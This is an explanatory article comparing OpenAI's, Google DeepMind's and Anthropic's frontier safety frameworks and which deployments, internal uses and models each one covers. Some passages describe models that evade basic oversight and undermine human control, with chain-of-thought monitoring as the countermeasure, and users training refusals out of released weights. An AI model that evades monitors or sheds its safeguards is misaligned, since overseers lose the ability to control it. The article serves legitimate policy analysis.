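# Which Deployments Do Frontier Safety Commitments Cover?

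## What is a frontier safety framework, and where do the models it describes run?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company states which severe risks it tests its strongest models for and what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its document the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, has a Frontier Safety Framework. The companies began writing these documents voluntarily, but California now requires large developers to publish one.

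A finished model usually runs in more than one place. The company's own engineers use it, often before anyone else does. Customers reach it in a chat app or through software that other firms have built on it. Some businesses and government agencies get it on special terms, and a company may also publish the model for anyone to download. Each of these settings is a deployment surface. A safeguard that works on one surface can be impossible on another, so judging a framework requires knowing which surfaces the company had in mind.

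### From a risk to a decision

Most frameworks have the same parts. The company names a risk domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and describes in advance how capable a model would have to be in that domain to become dangerous. This description is called a capability threshold (Google calls it a Critical Capability Level). The company tests new models against the threshold, and a model that reaches it must have certain safeguards before the company goes ahead. Someone then has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that all twelve have measures against misuse, nine have capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a release.

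OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three domains: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI adds a domain only if it can trace a plausible path to severe harm and measure the relevant ability. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and it must be either immediate or irreversible. Each domain has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks from them without human help.

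An OpenAI model called Astra went through the whole procedure in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, presents the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI was concerned that those flaws had been in Astra's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become known more recently. Astra also did well on that test, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

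OpenAI then added safeguards. It trained Astra to refuse more often. When tested on OpenAI's own collection of attempts to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop an unauthorised action, and at first it limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. It released the model on 3 September and summarised the evidence in its *Safety overview* (2026). Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result.

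Readers of the 2025 document could not have predicted that outcome. Its cybersecurity entry for Critical contains no safeguards, only an instruction to halt further development until OpenAI has specified some. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, strengthened its protections in the meantime, and then judged them sufficient itself. By mid-August it was also preparing a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

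Other companies' documents are similarly loose. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that graded twelve of them, found the commitments too vague to predict what a company would decide or to establish afterwards whether it had kept them. A company that copied every leading practice of its peers would still score only 54%, three times the median. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that works on AI risk, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

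### Catastrophes only

Frameworks mostly deal with catastrophes. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and it handles lesser harms by other means. Anthropic (2026) likewise describes its policy as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. But METR points out that Cohere, a Canadian developer, and the chipmaker Nvidia also list risks such as unlawful discrimination.

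Separate documents cover everything below the bar. Usage policies set out what customers may do with a model. Product rules govern a particular app, for instance how it treats children. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how a model ought to behave in general. A chatbot that gives a teenager terrible advice may violate several of these documents while the company still fully complies with its frontier safety framework.

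### Protecting users' access and protecting the weights

A deployment safeguard limits what people can get out of a running model. One example is a classifier, a separate model that reads prompts and answers and cuts off an answer when it turns into, say, instructions for growing a dangerous pathogen. A security safeguard protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. For example, Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that an employee who wants access to the weights must give a reason and get a colleague's approval.

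The classifier is meant to stop customers from misusing the model, and the approval rule is meant to stop thieves and disloyal staff. Both are needed because the classifier runs only on the company's servers, so it has no effect on a stolen copy of the weights, and even perfect security for the weights would not stop a paying customer from asking the model for help making a weapon.

Companies also require these safeguards at different points, and even within one framework the requirements can depend on the type of risk as well as where the model is used. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High biological level needs strong security controls, and it needs safeguards against misuse before external deployment, meaning before OpenAI makes it available to anyone outside the company. A model at the High level for AI self-improvement needs only the security controls. For cybersecurity,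 OpenAI added a condition that the biological entry lacks. Before large-scale use inside the company, the model needs safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend.

### From one company's policy to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic put the first one into effect on 19 September that year. OpenAI followed with a beta version in December, a date that Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) confirms. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 has been in force since 8 July.

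At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company pledged to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, bringing the total to twenty.

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by METR's December 2025 count. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes six without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI on its devices. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found no published framework from Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba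 never signed the commitments and have no framework.

As written, the Seoul commitments are broad. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, in which the signatories agree to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agree to consider the context in which they develop and deploy a model and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy it at all. The South Korean minister quoted in the UK government's press release expected safety measures throughout "design, development, deployment and use".

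The wording leaves companies room to interpret it. The signatories defined "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "deploy", so each company could decide whether use by its own staff counts. The words "as appropriate" leave testing during training to the company's discretion. The signatories promised security controls for "unreleased model weights", a duty that ends when a company publishes them. They also allowed companies to consider deployment contexts when setting thresholds, so a company can consistently judge the same model too dangerous for the public but acceptable for a dozen vetted laboratories. That may well be the right judgement, but it means the promise depends partly on where the company chooses to deploy the model.

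### Six places where a model can run

Whoever runs the computer decides what runs alongside the model. A classifier is a separate program, so it works only where someone has installed it between the user and the model. Monitoring requires access to the traffic, and account bans require user accounts. But the model learns refusals in training and stores them in its weights, so they go wherever the weights go. They are also the only deployment safeguard that someone with the weights can remove by training the model further.

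| Surface | Who can reach the model | Who can see prompts and answers | Which safeguards are possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the company's automated systems | The company | All of them, plus isolation from the internet |
| Consumer app | Nearly anyone | The company | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring, account bans, rules built into the app |
| API | Developers, and the users of whatever they build | The company and the developer | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring, bans on the developer's account |
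| Business service | A customer's employees | The customer, and the company or a cloud host as the contract allows | The same as for the API, with changes by agreement |
| Government system | Authorised officials | The agency, and on a closed network often nobody else | Refusals, contract terms, and classifiers if they run on the agency's system |
| Released weights | Anyone who downloads them | Whoever runs the copy | Refusals, until someone trains them away |

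An API, or application programming interface, is a channel through which other firms' software sends prompts to the model. It puts more parties between the company and the user. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, distinguishes among the developer that trains a model, the inference provider that hosts and runs it, and the deployer that offers it to users. In a consumer app, one company plays all three roles. Elsewhere, the roles may be split among three companies, each of which sees only part of how the model is used.

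The same safeguard can therefore work slightly differently on different surfaces. OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorised behaviour both in its own products and in the API. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. OpenAI says that in the API the task stops, probably because a program using the API may have no person watching who could review the action.

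Every safeguard is available when a company runs a model on its own premises, but staff there often have reason to turn safeguards down. Testers measuring the full extent of a dangerous ability have to let the model show it, and OpenAI acknowledges running models with reduced safeguards in its internal cyber tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) therefore treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own protections.

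### One promise on its way through the surfaces

Suppose a company trains a new model and promises in its framework that, before external deployment, it will add a classifier that blocks any real help with building a biological weapon.

During training, the company's machines store copies of the partly trained weights, so the security safeguards are needed from the first week. The classifier is not needed yet, because nobody outside the company can send the model a prompt. Testers then run the model without its usual restrictions and find that it has reached the biological threshold. Meanwhile, the company's engineers start using it to write code. The company promised to use the classifier for external deployment, so that commitment does not yet apply. The company may switch the classifier on anyway. If it doesn't, the model could help an employee with a pathogen without the company breaking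 any commitment.

The company then adds the model to its chat app, where the promise applies most directly. The classifier checks every conversation, and the company can close the account of anyone who keeps trying. The classifier also runs on the API, but a tutoring firm's ten thousand pupils may all use the model through the firm's single account. The company then struggles to tell one persistent user from forty curious ones, and banning the account would cut off all the firm's pupils.

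A vaccine laboratory might complain that the classifier blocks its legitimate work. If the company vets the laboratory and is satisfied, it can relax the classifier for that customer. The model then, by design, gives the laboratory answers that the company would withhold from the public, and safety depends on the vetting. In 2024 Anthropic planned a tiered access system of this kind, in which checks on a partner's trustworthiness and purpose would compensate for adjusted safeguards. A defence ministry might ask for a copy of the model on a network with no outside connection. The company can supply the classifier too, if the ministry agrees to run it, but the company no longer sees the traffic and would not learn of a failure unless the ministry reported it.

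Two years later the company has stronger models and publishes the weights of this one. People download them within hours. Their copies run without the classifier, which is still on the company's servers, and some users train the refusals away. The model can still do everything it could do in the chat app, and the company cannot recall the copies.

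## How can a reader tell which deployments a framework covers?

Companies rarely state the coverage of a promise in one place. Google's framework, for example, has a section headed "Scope" that describes the risks and leaves out the settings, while the limits on particular promises are in the last sentence of a bullet point, a footnote or the glossary. A reader can find such limits by putting the same five questions to every promise:

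1. Which models does it apply to?
2. Which event triggers it: the end of a training run, the first use by staff, or a release to outsiders?
3. Which risk is it meant to reduce?
4. Does the company promise a deployment safeguard or a security safeguard?
5. How firmly does the company commit itself? "Will" is stronger than "may" or "where appropriate", and a footnote can take back part of what the main text promises.

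To tell which uses a promise like "We will apply safeguards before deployment" covers, a reader needs to know both what the company means by "deployment" and which risks it has in mind. If it means release to outsiders and is considering only biological weapons, the promise doesn't cover an employee who uses the model to break into a bank's computers.

Google's framework is good practice because its rules for staff differ by risk. Google DeepMind lists four versions, the first from May 2024. The latest is version 3.1, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April.

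### When Google has to test a model

Google's framework applies to general-purpose models whose abilities in reasoning and carrying out tasks come near or exceed those of Google's other models. This threshold therefore rises as Google's best model improves. Google counts versions as one model if they stem mainly from the same foundational training run.

The main test is the critical capability assessment, in which Google works out how close a model is to each capability threshold. Google promises to do this before it first deploys a new frontier model externally. It assesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new abilities that Google believes could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

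Google makes no equivalent promise for when its own staff start using a model. It does commit to managing risk throughout development "as appropriate", and it checks various versions of a model after post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. Google uses this lighter check, based on factors such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, to decide whether to do the full assessment.

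Google's duties about internal use begin only once an assessment has shown that a model has reached a threshold. Google may well test early, but the only fixed deadline for testing is the first external release, so staff could use a model for months before it is tested.

Testing early would not entirely solve the problem for one threshold. A model reaches Google's first level for machine-learning research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has become substantially faster than in the past. A model that meets this definition has already been used inside the company, so reaching the threshold cannot prompt a review before that use begins.

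Google partly addresses this by setting alert thresholds slightly below the real ones, to catch a model that might reach a real threshold before its next assessment. It can use both test scores and its own records of how fast research is progressing. After an alert, Google has to examine the model and draw up a response plan. That plan may consist of moving the alert threshold, if Google finds the risk acceptable and the model still far from the real threshold.

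This threshold may not be far off. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers the company's newest large model, reports that AI was automating some components of AI research, with humans still involved, but had not significantly accelerated the research end to end.

### Different rules for misuse and for research

Google sorts the dangers into two groups. The first, misuse, covers people using a model to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or manipulate others on a large scale. The second, machine-learning research and misalignment, covers models that speed up or automate AI research and models that might undermine human control.

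For a model at a misuse threshold, Google has to find that deployment safeguards have reduced the residual risk (the risk that remains with them in place) to an acceptable level. This condition applies "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For a model at a research or misalignment threshold, it applies to external deployment and "high-risk internal deployment", but not to further development.

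The glossary defines external deployment as any release to an entity outside Google, whether to a few organisations or to the whole public, and internal deployment as a release to Google's employees only. Internal deployment is high-risk when employees use the model for something that could enable a severe threat. Google's two examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine-learning research. For any other use, someone at Google has to decide whether it is high-risk.

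The table shows where Google must find the residual risk acceptable after applying deployment safeguards.

| Use of a model that has reached a threshold | Misuse | Machine-learning research and misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Further development | No | No |
| Ordinary use by Google staff | No | No |
| High-risk use by Google staff | No | Yes |
| Small private release to outsiders | Yes, but Google may skip the capability assessment | Yes, but Google may skip the capability assessment |
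| General release | Yes | Yes |

The security condition has no such gaps, because it applies wherever a model runs, from the moment an assessment places the model at a threshold. It is therefore the only one of the two conditions that could delay further training. Google takes its security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. For misuse, Google recommends level 2+, which it added to the scale to give extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for one that can do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at about the same cost.

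However, these levels are recommendations. Google may decide that its existing security is adequate, for instance because it matches the security of similar models, or that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Google also counts consumer apps, APIs, business services and government systems all as external deployments. It says it will tailor safeguards to each use, and that a small private release may pose much less risk than a public one. But a reader can't tell from the framework which safeguards would apply to chat users but not to API customers.

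### Does Google's reason hold up?

Google explains in a footnote that the two groups of risks need different deployment safeguards because different deployments could lead to severe harm. It doesn't elaborate, but the reasoning is easy to infer. To cause a catastrophe through misuse, someone has to want one and get help from a model. That person is more likely to be among the millions of strangers who can use a public app than among a company's staff, who are far fewer and known to the company.

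A model that accelerates AI research could do harm without any malicious user. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) cites the potential for "undirected action" by such models and the likelihood that developers will build them into how they make and deploy AI. Most of that work happens inside the company, so a rule that covered only public releases would miss much of the danger.

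This is a convincing account of where most of the risk lies, but a weaker reason for requiring no deployment safeguards at all against misuse by staff. In a paragraph added in version 3.1, Google concludes that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal effectively with insider misuse, and that it needs nothing more "at this stage". It gives no test results or figures to support this. A background check may keep a dangerous person from being hired, but it doesn't stop one who passes it or someone who becomes dangerous later.

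Google takes insiders more seriously when the danger is theft. Its level 2+ security is partly a defence against them, and may include dedicated insider-risk teams and simulated attacks. One argument for the difference is that an employee who copies the weights can keep the model forever and train its refusals away, whereas one who asks it questions on Google's own computers may leave a record and can lose access. But that argument depends on somebody checking what employees ask, and Google does not promise to check for a model that has reached only a misuse threshold.

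A hacker with an employee's login could also query an unreleased model without copying its weights. Access restrictions are meant to prevent this, but if they fail, the framework does not guarantee that a classifier will be running on the internal version.

Google's division works least well for cyberattacks. Google classes hacking as misuse, which assumes a human attacker, but a model that is good at breaking into systems might also do so while carrying out an ordinary task for an employee. OpenAI allows for this by requiring safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of models at the High cyber level. A Google model that had reached only the cyber threshold would need no such safeguards internally, even if Google used it on its own security infrastructure, which is one of the glossary's two examples of high-risk use.

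In practice, a model that capable may well have reached another threshold in Version 3.1, the one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it when it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight so well that, without further safeguards, Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. Google then has to assess the risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk internal use. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. But Google may also accept the risk on the grounds that the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies.

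The stealth threshold could close much of the gap for cyber if Google recognises when a model has reached it. In the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, doubts that outsiders can tell how Google would recognise this. The definition is vague, and Google doesn't specify which tests it would use.

### How firm are the promises?

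Google's most binding sentence on misuse covers external release. Google can release a model that has reached a threshold "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". For the more serious thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, Google also needs a safety case, a written argument that others can assess, showing how it has made the risk acceptable.

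That sentence does not contain the word "may", but much depends on who makes up the governance function and what they find acceptable. Google devotes one paragraph to governance, and the GovAI commentary points out that the paragraph does not specify who makes which decision, who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree.

What counts as acceptable also depends partly on other companies. If a competitor's public model has reached the same misuse threshold and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk. A model could therefore fail the review in March and pass in April with the same safeguards, because another company released a less protected model in between. This reasoning makes sense for a single decision, since withholding the model would prevent little harm, but if every company follows it, the least careful company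 sets the standard for all of them.

Footnote 4 makes an exception to the promise of testing before release. Google may skip the critical capability assessment for a "low-risk" external deployment, such as a release to a small number of trusted testers, but the governance function must first conclude that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. This is sensible for a dozen testers whose job is to find out what the model can do, since Google could not reasonably require the full results before they start.

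The glossary defines "low-risk" external deployments as small, private releases restricted to particular groups or organisations. This definition is a problem because it covers who gets the model but not what the model can do or which safeguards are switched on.

Google's release of Gemini 4 Argon in autumn 2026 shows why it could matter which deployments a framework covers. On 30 September, Google announced that it was withholding the model from the public for the time being (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The model went first to trusted cyber defenders, without cyber guardrails (Zorz, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*, 2026). On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

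Google assessed Argon against its cyber threshold, and the October safety report has a chapter on the subject. But if the group of defenders was small enough, the September release would fit the glossary's definition of low-risk, even though those users had a very capable model with fewer restrictions than the public version would later have. Footnote 4 would then have allowed Google to begin the release without the assessment, as long as the governance function accepted the risk.

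The wording is even looser in Google's promises about governments. If a model reaches a Critical Capability Level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities when doing so would help safety.

### What changed between the two latest versions

Some of these limits applied before the text stated them explicitly. In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September 2025, the condition on misuse safeguards already applied "only for external deployment, not further development". Version 3.1 added "internal deployment" to the list of exclusions, which spelled out what "only" had implied and ruled out a broader reading.

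The rule for research risks changed more. Version 3.0 was the first to extend safety-case reviews to internal use. Flynn and colleagues explained that "large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk". Seven months later Google replaced "large scale" with "high-risk". The new wording covers a small team's use of a model to rewrite the company's security systems, which the old wording probably missed. But it no longer covers a model that every employee uses for everyday work, unless Google considers that work high-risk. The new criterion is closer to the actual danger, but it leaves more to Google's judgement, and the riskiness of a use is harder to check than the number of users.

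Google also made it easier to avoid a full assessment. Version 3.0 promised a risk assessment for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, without the footnote that now exempts trusted testers. Under version 3.0, meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance were also enough to trigger a further assessment of a later version. Now they trigger one only if Google also believes that the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

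Other changes went in the opposite direction. Version 3.0 introduced Google's conditions for accepting a risk with "if, for example", which made them illustrations; version 3.1 drops "for example". Misalignment had been an exploratory topic with no conditions attached, and Google had said only that it "may" apply monitoring to high-stakes internal uses. The stealth threshold now comes with regular assessments, and Google commits to adding safeguards when it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable. Version 3.1 also added a lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, covering models that could contribute to significant but not severe harm, and raised the recommended security for misuse from level 2 to level 2+.

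Version 3.1 dropped the second level of misalignment risk without directly replacing it. Version 3.0 had defined that level as one where a model could undermine human control even while someone was monitoring its relevant outputs. Google had no safeguard for that case and described it as a subject for future research. The stealth threshold in version 3.1 closely follows the old first level, where a model can get around basic oversight.

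Google's own summary of the changes covers the new thresholds, the stronger security and the glossary. It also mentions "more detail on our risk management process", but not the exception for trusted testers, the conclusion about insider misuse, or the switch from large-scale to high-risk use. The GovAI commentary, which describes version 3.1 as an improvement overall, doesn't discuss these three changes either. A reader has to compare the two versions side by side to find them.

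### What the published comparisons measure

Several organisations have compared the companies' frameworks, but mostly to assess how complete or good they are. METR checked twelve policies for nine elements and recorded which companies had each one. Eleven had security measures for model weights, and eight had conditions for halting development. Seven aimed to bring out a model's full abilities during testing to avoid underestimating them. A separate table lists the threats each policy addresses.

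By that count, Google's version 3.0 had all nine elements, as did the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. METR's tables show what a company has left out altogether. But a company gets the same entry for deployment safeguards whether it applies them to every use of a model or only to external uses, as Google does for misuse.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on all their safety work, including their frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Institute also surveys companies about internal deployment, but the letter grade averages their answers with everything else. A company could improve its grade by publishing more about its governance without changing what its safeguards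 cover.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where accidents can kill. The criteria cover identifying, analysing and treating risks, and governing that process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. The scores measure how closely a framework follows good risk management. They do not show separately how well it covers staff use, an API or a government system, so two companies with the same score could protect quite different deployments.

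## Which models and releases count as covered at all?

A company can keep every promise in its framework and still release a model without the tests or safeguards described there, if it decides that the framework does not apply. A covered model is one to which the company applies its framework, and a covered deployment is a particular release or use to which the company applies it. A model can be covered without all of its deployments being covered. For example, a company may test a model thoroughly in March and then have to decide in June whether letting customers retrain it is a new deployment that needs another assessment.

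### What brings a model into scope

Companies use four kinds of trigger, often in combination. The simplest is the arrival of a new frontier model. Google, for example, has to assess one before its first release outside the company. This works for a big launch, but someone must decide whether a model is at the frontier, and whether it is new or just a version of an old one. A significant gain in capability can also be a trigger, which catches updates that the company doesn't present as new models. But the company usually has to run tests to know about the gain.

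A change in deployment conditions can bring a model back for review even if its abilities are the same, because people can now do something new with it. Finally, a training-compute threshold covers any model whose training took more than a set number of calculations. Some AI laws use such thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, so it also depends on these thresholds, unlike the company's Preparedness Framework.

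Compute is easy to count before a company runs any safety tests, but it can be a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that advances in reasoning let the company improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs".

### The deployments on OpenAI's list

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report deals with the risks. A Safeguards Report is an internal account of how a deployment could lead to severe harm and how well the safeguards would prevent it. OpenAI gives four examples of covered deployments:

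- every frontier model that it plans to deploy externally, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI uses
- any significant change in an existing model's deployment conditions that makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable, such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant features
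- incremental updates and distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

This list is broad and includes some systems that never leave the company. But an internal agent has to be a substantial advance to count. If a new agent were no better than the last one but had access to more sensitive systems, it would be covered only if OpenAI treated the new access as a significant change in deployment conditions.

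Fine-tuning, which is training a finished model further on chosen examples, can weaken the model's refusals. OpenAI's tests are supposed to reflect this. For example, if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, its testers should fine-tune the model themselves to see what an attacker could make it do.

A distilled model is usually a smaller model that learns from the answers of a larger one. In a footnote, OpenAI says that a model it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has increased significantly. That is a sensible default, since a model derived from a harmless one is usually harmless too. But OpenAI can't discover an unexpected gain without looking for one, so it needs to at least quickly test models it does not yet consider covered.

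The footnote also exempts fewer models than it once did. In April 2025, OpenAI believed that, even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not pose severe biological or cyber risks. Astra has since reached the Critical level, and the footnote does not exempt a small model distilled from Astra.

A model outside the list can still have safeguards. OpenAI expects to reuse many of them, so a new version of a dangerous model may not need a new Safeguards Report if the old one still applies. The greater concern is that OpenAI could wrongly consider a model too weak to matter. Its Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision in unclear cases, and the framework does not require OpenAI to publish the decision or its reasons.

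Coverage also depends on where OpenAI sets its thresholds, because fewer models could plausibly reach a higher threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate concern about the thresholds, especially the ones for cyberattacks.

### How Anthropic compares a new model with earlier ones

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic relies partly on a schedule, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models that Anthropic has publicly deployed as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. This includes small and specialised models, so Anthropic does not have to decide whether each one is a frontier model. It may analyse similar models together.

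Between Risk Reports, Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in a Risk Report, system card or other public document. A different rule applies to internal models.

Suppose Anthropic releases five updates without analysing any of them, and each is slightly better than the last. If it compared each update only with its predecessor, it might never find a significant gain. But it compares them with models it has already analysed, so the small gains add up, and the fourth or fifth update may trigger an analysis.

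A model that falls just short of the trigger can go without an analysis for months. If Anthropic releases it the day after a report's coverage date, the next report may not appear for about seven months. If Anthropic withdraws the model before the next coverage date, no report has to cover it.

The trigger also depends only on capability, so the policy would not require an early analysis if Anthropic began letting customers fine-tune an existing model. Anthropic would instead report noteworthy changes to its safeguards, generally in the next Risk Report. OpenAI's list, by contrast, gives fine-tuning as an example of a change that can count. Anthropic's policy does not make clear how the rule applies to a specialised model that is worse than Anthropic's best model at most tasks but much better at biology, or whether a model available only to selected customers is "publicly deployed".

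Anthropic's current policy doesn't attach a number to "significantly", but an earlier rule was more precise. From October 2024, the company had to carry out a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as the number of calculations, so doubling both the compute and the efficiency of training would have been enough. An auditor with access to the company's records could have checked, at least roughly, whether an assessment was due.

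### GPT-4.1 and the missing system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions on 14 April 2025, at first only through the API. Willison (2025), in *GPT-4.1*, noted that they scored higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on coding benchmarks. GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o by 21.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*.

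OpenAI did not publish a system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said the model "is not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate one (TechCrunch, *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

The next day, OpenAI published the current version of its Preparedness Framework. In the announcement, it promised to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release", as it had done for GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. These examples make the decision about GPT-4.1 harder to understand. They include both models that GPT-4.1 had beaten at coding. They also include o3-mini, a small model, so size alone can't determine which models count.

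OpenAI's position is still defensible. The company already had reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and the framework's two examples of frontier models, o1 and o3, are both reasoning models. GPT-4.1 could be better than GPT-4o at coding and still have no plausible chance of reaching a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks. But without a safety report, outsiders could not check this at launch.

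In May 2025, OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and GPT-4.1 mini for all users (TechCrunch, 2025). This gave the models a much larger audience, but it is unclear from OpenAI's examples of changed deployment conditions whether moving a model from the API to a consumer app counts as such a change. The move may matter little for weapons misuse, since a determined person could already have opened an API account.

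The missing card does not show that OpenAI skipped its tests. Publication has a separate condition in the framework, where OpenAI promises public results only for "major deployments" and does not define the term. OpenAI can therefore test a model, conclude that it is below every threshold, and publish nothing.

### Previews, staged releases and specialised models

Google faced similar criticism that spring. In late March 2025 it publicly released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model. It published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said it had tested the model for safety but considered the release experimental, and planned to publish the card when the model became generally available.

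A company may reasonably want to finish a model before documenting it, but the label "experimental" makes no difference to someone who wants to misuse the model. Under Google's current framework, a public preview is too large for the low-risk exception, so Google has to assess a new frontier model before previewing it. Google could still release the preview before publishing the results of that assessment.

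In a staged release, a company gives a small group access first and gradually widens it, so that it can find problems while few people are using the model. Google moved Gemini 4 Argon from restricted release to general access in about two weeks. A framework that covered only new models would apply to the first stage but not to the later ones, which reach far more people. OpenAI's rule on changed deployment conditions can cover the later stages if OpenAI considers the change significant.

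Specialised models can count too. In November 2026, OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a model for finding exploitable software flaws, and published a system card for it. GPT-4.1 was also somewhat specialised, since OpenAI built it for developers, but GPT-6 Cyber specialises in one of the three domains that the Preparedness Framework covers.

### Why not test every release?

Thorough testing is slow. OpenAI's "deep dives" can involve outside experts and laboratory studies, which would make little sense for an update that only changes a chatbot's tone. Anthropic originally required a comprehensive assessment after three months of accumulated improvements. It extended the interval to six months because, according to its changelog, teams were spending their time on frequent evaluations instead of making the tests more comprehensive and improving their methods.

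These reasons justify reserving the most demanding tests for large changes, but not skipping the simpler ones. OpenAI has built a set of automated tests because it now updates its models so often. Its legal framework also allows for "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, though OpenAI says only that it "may" run them.

Under that document, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work on a report that will soon be out of date, but a company that releases models frequently could use the exception repeatedly.

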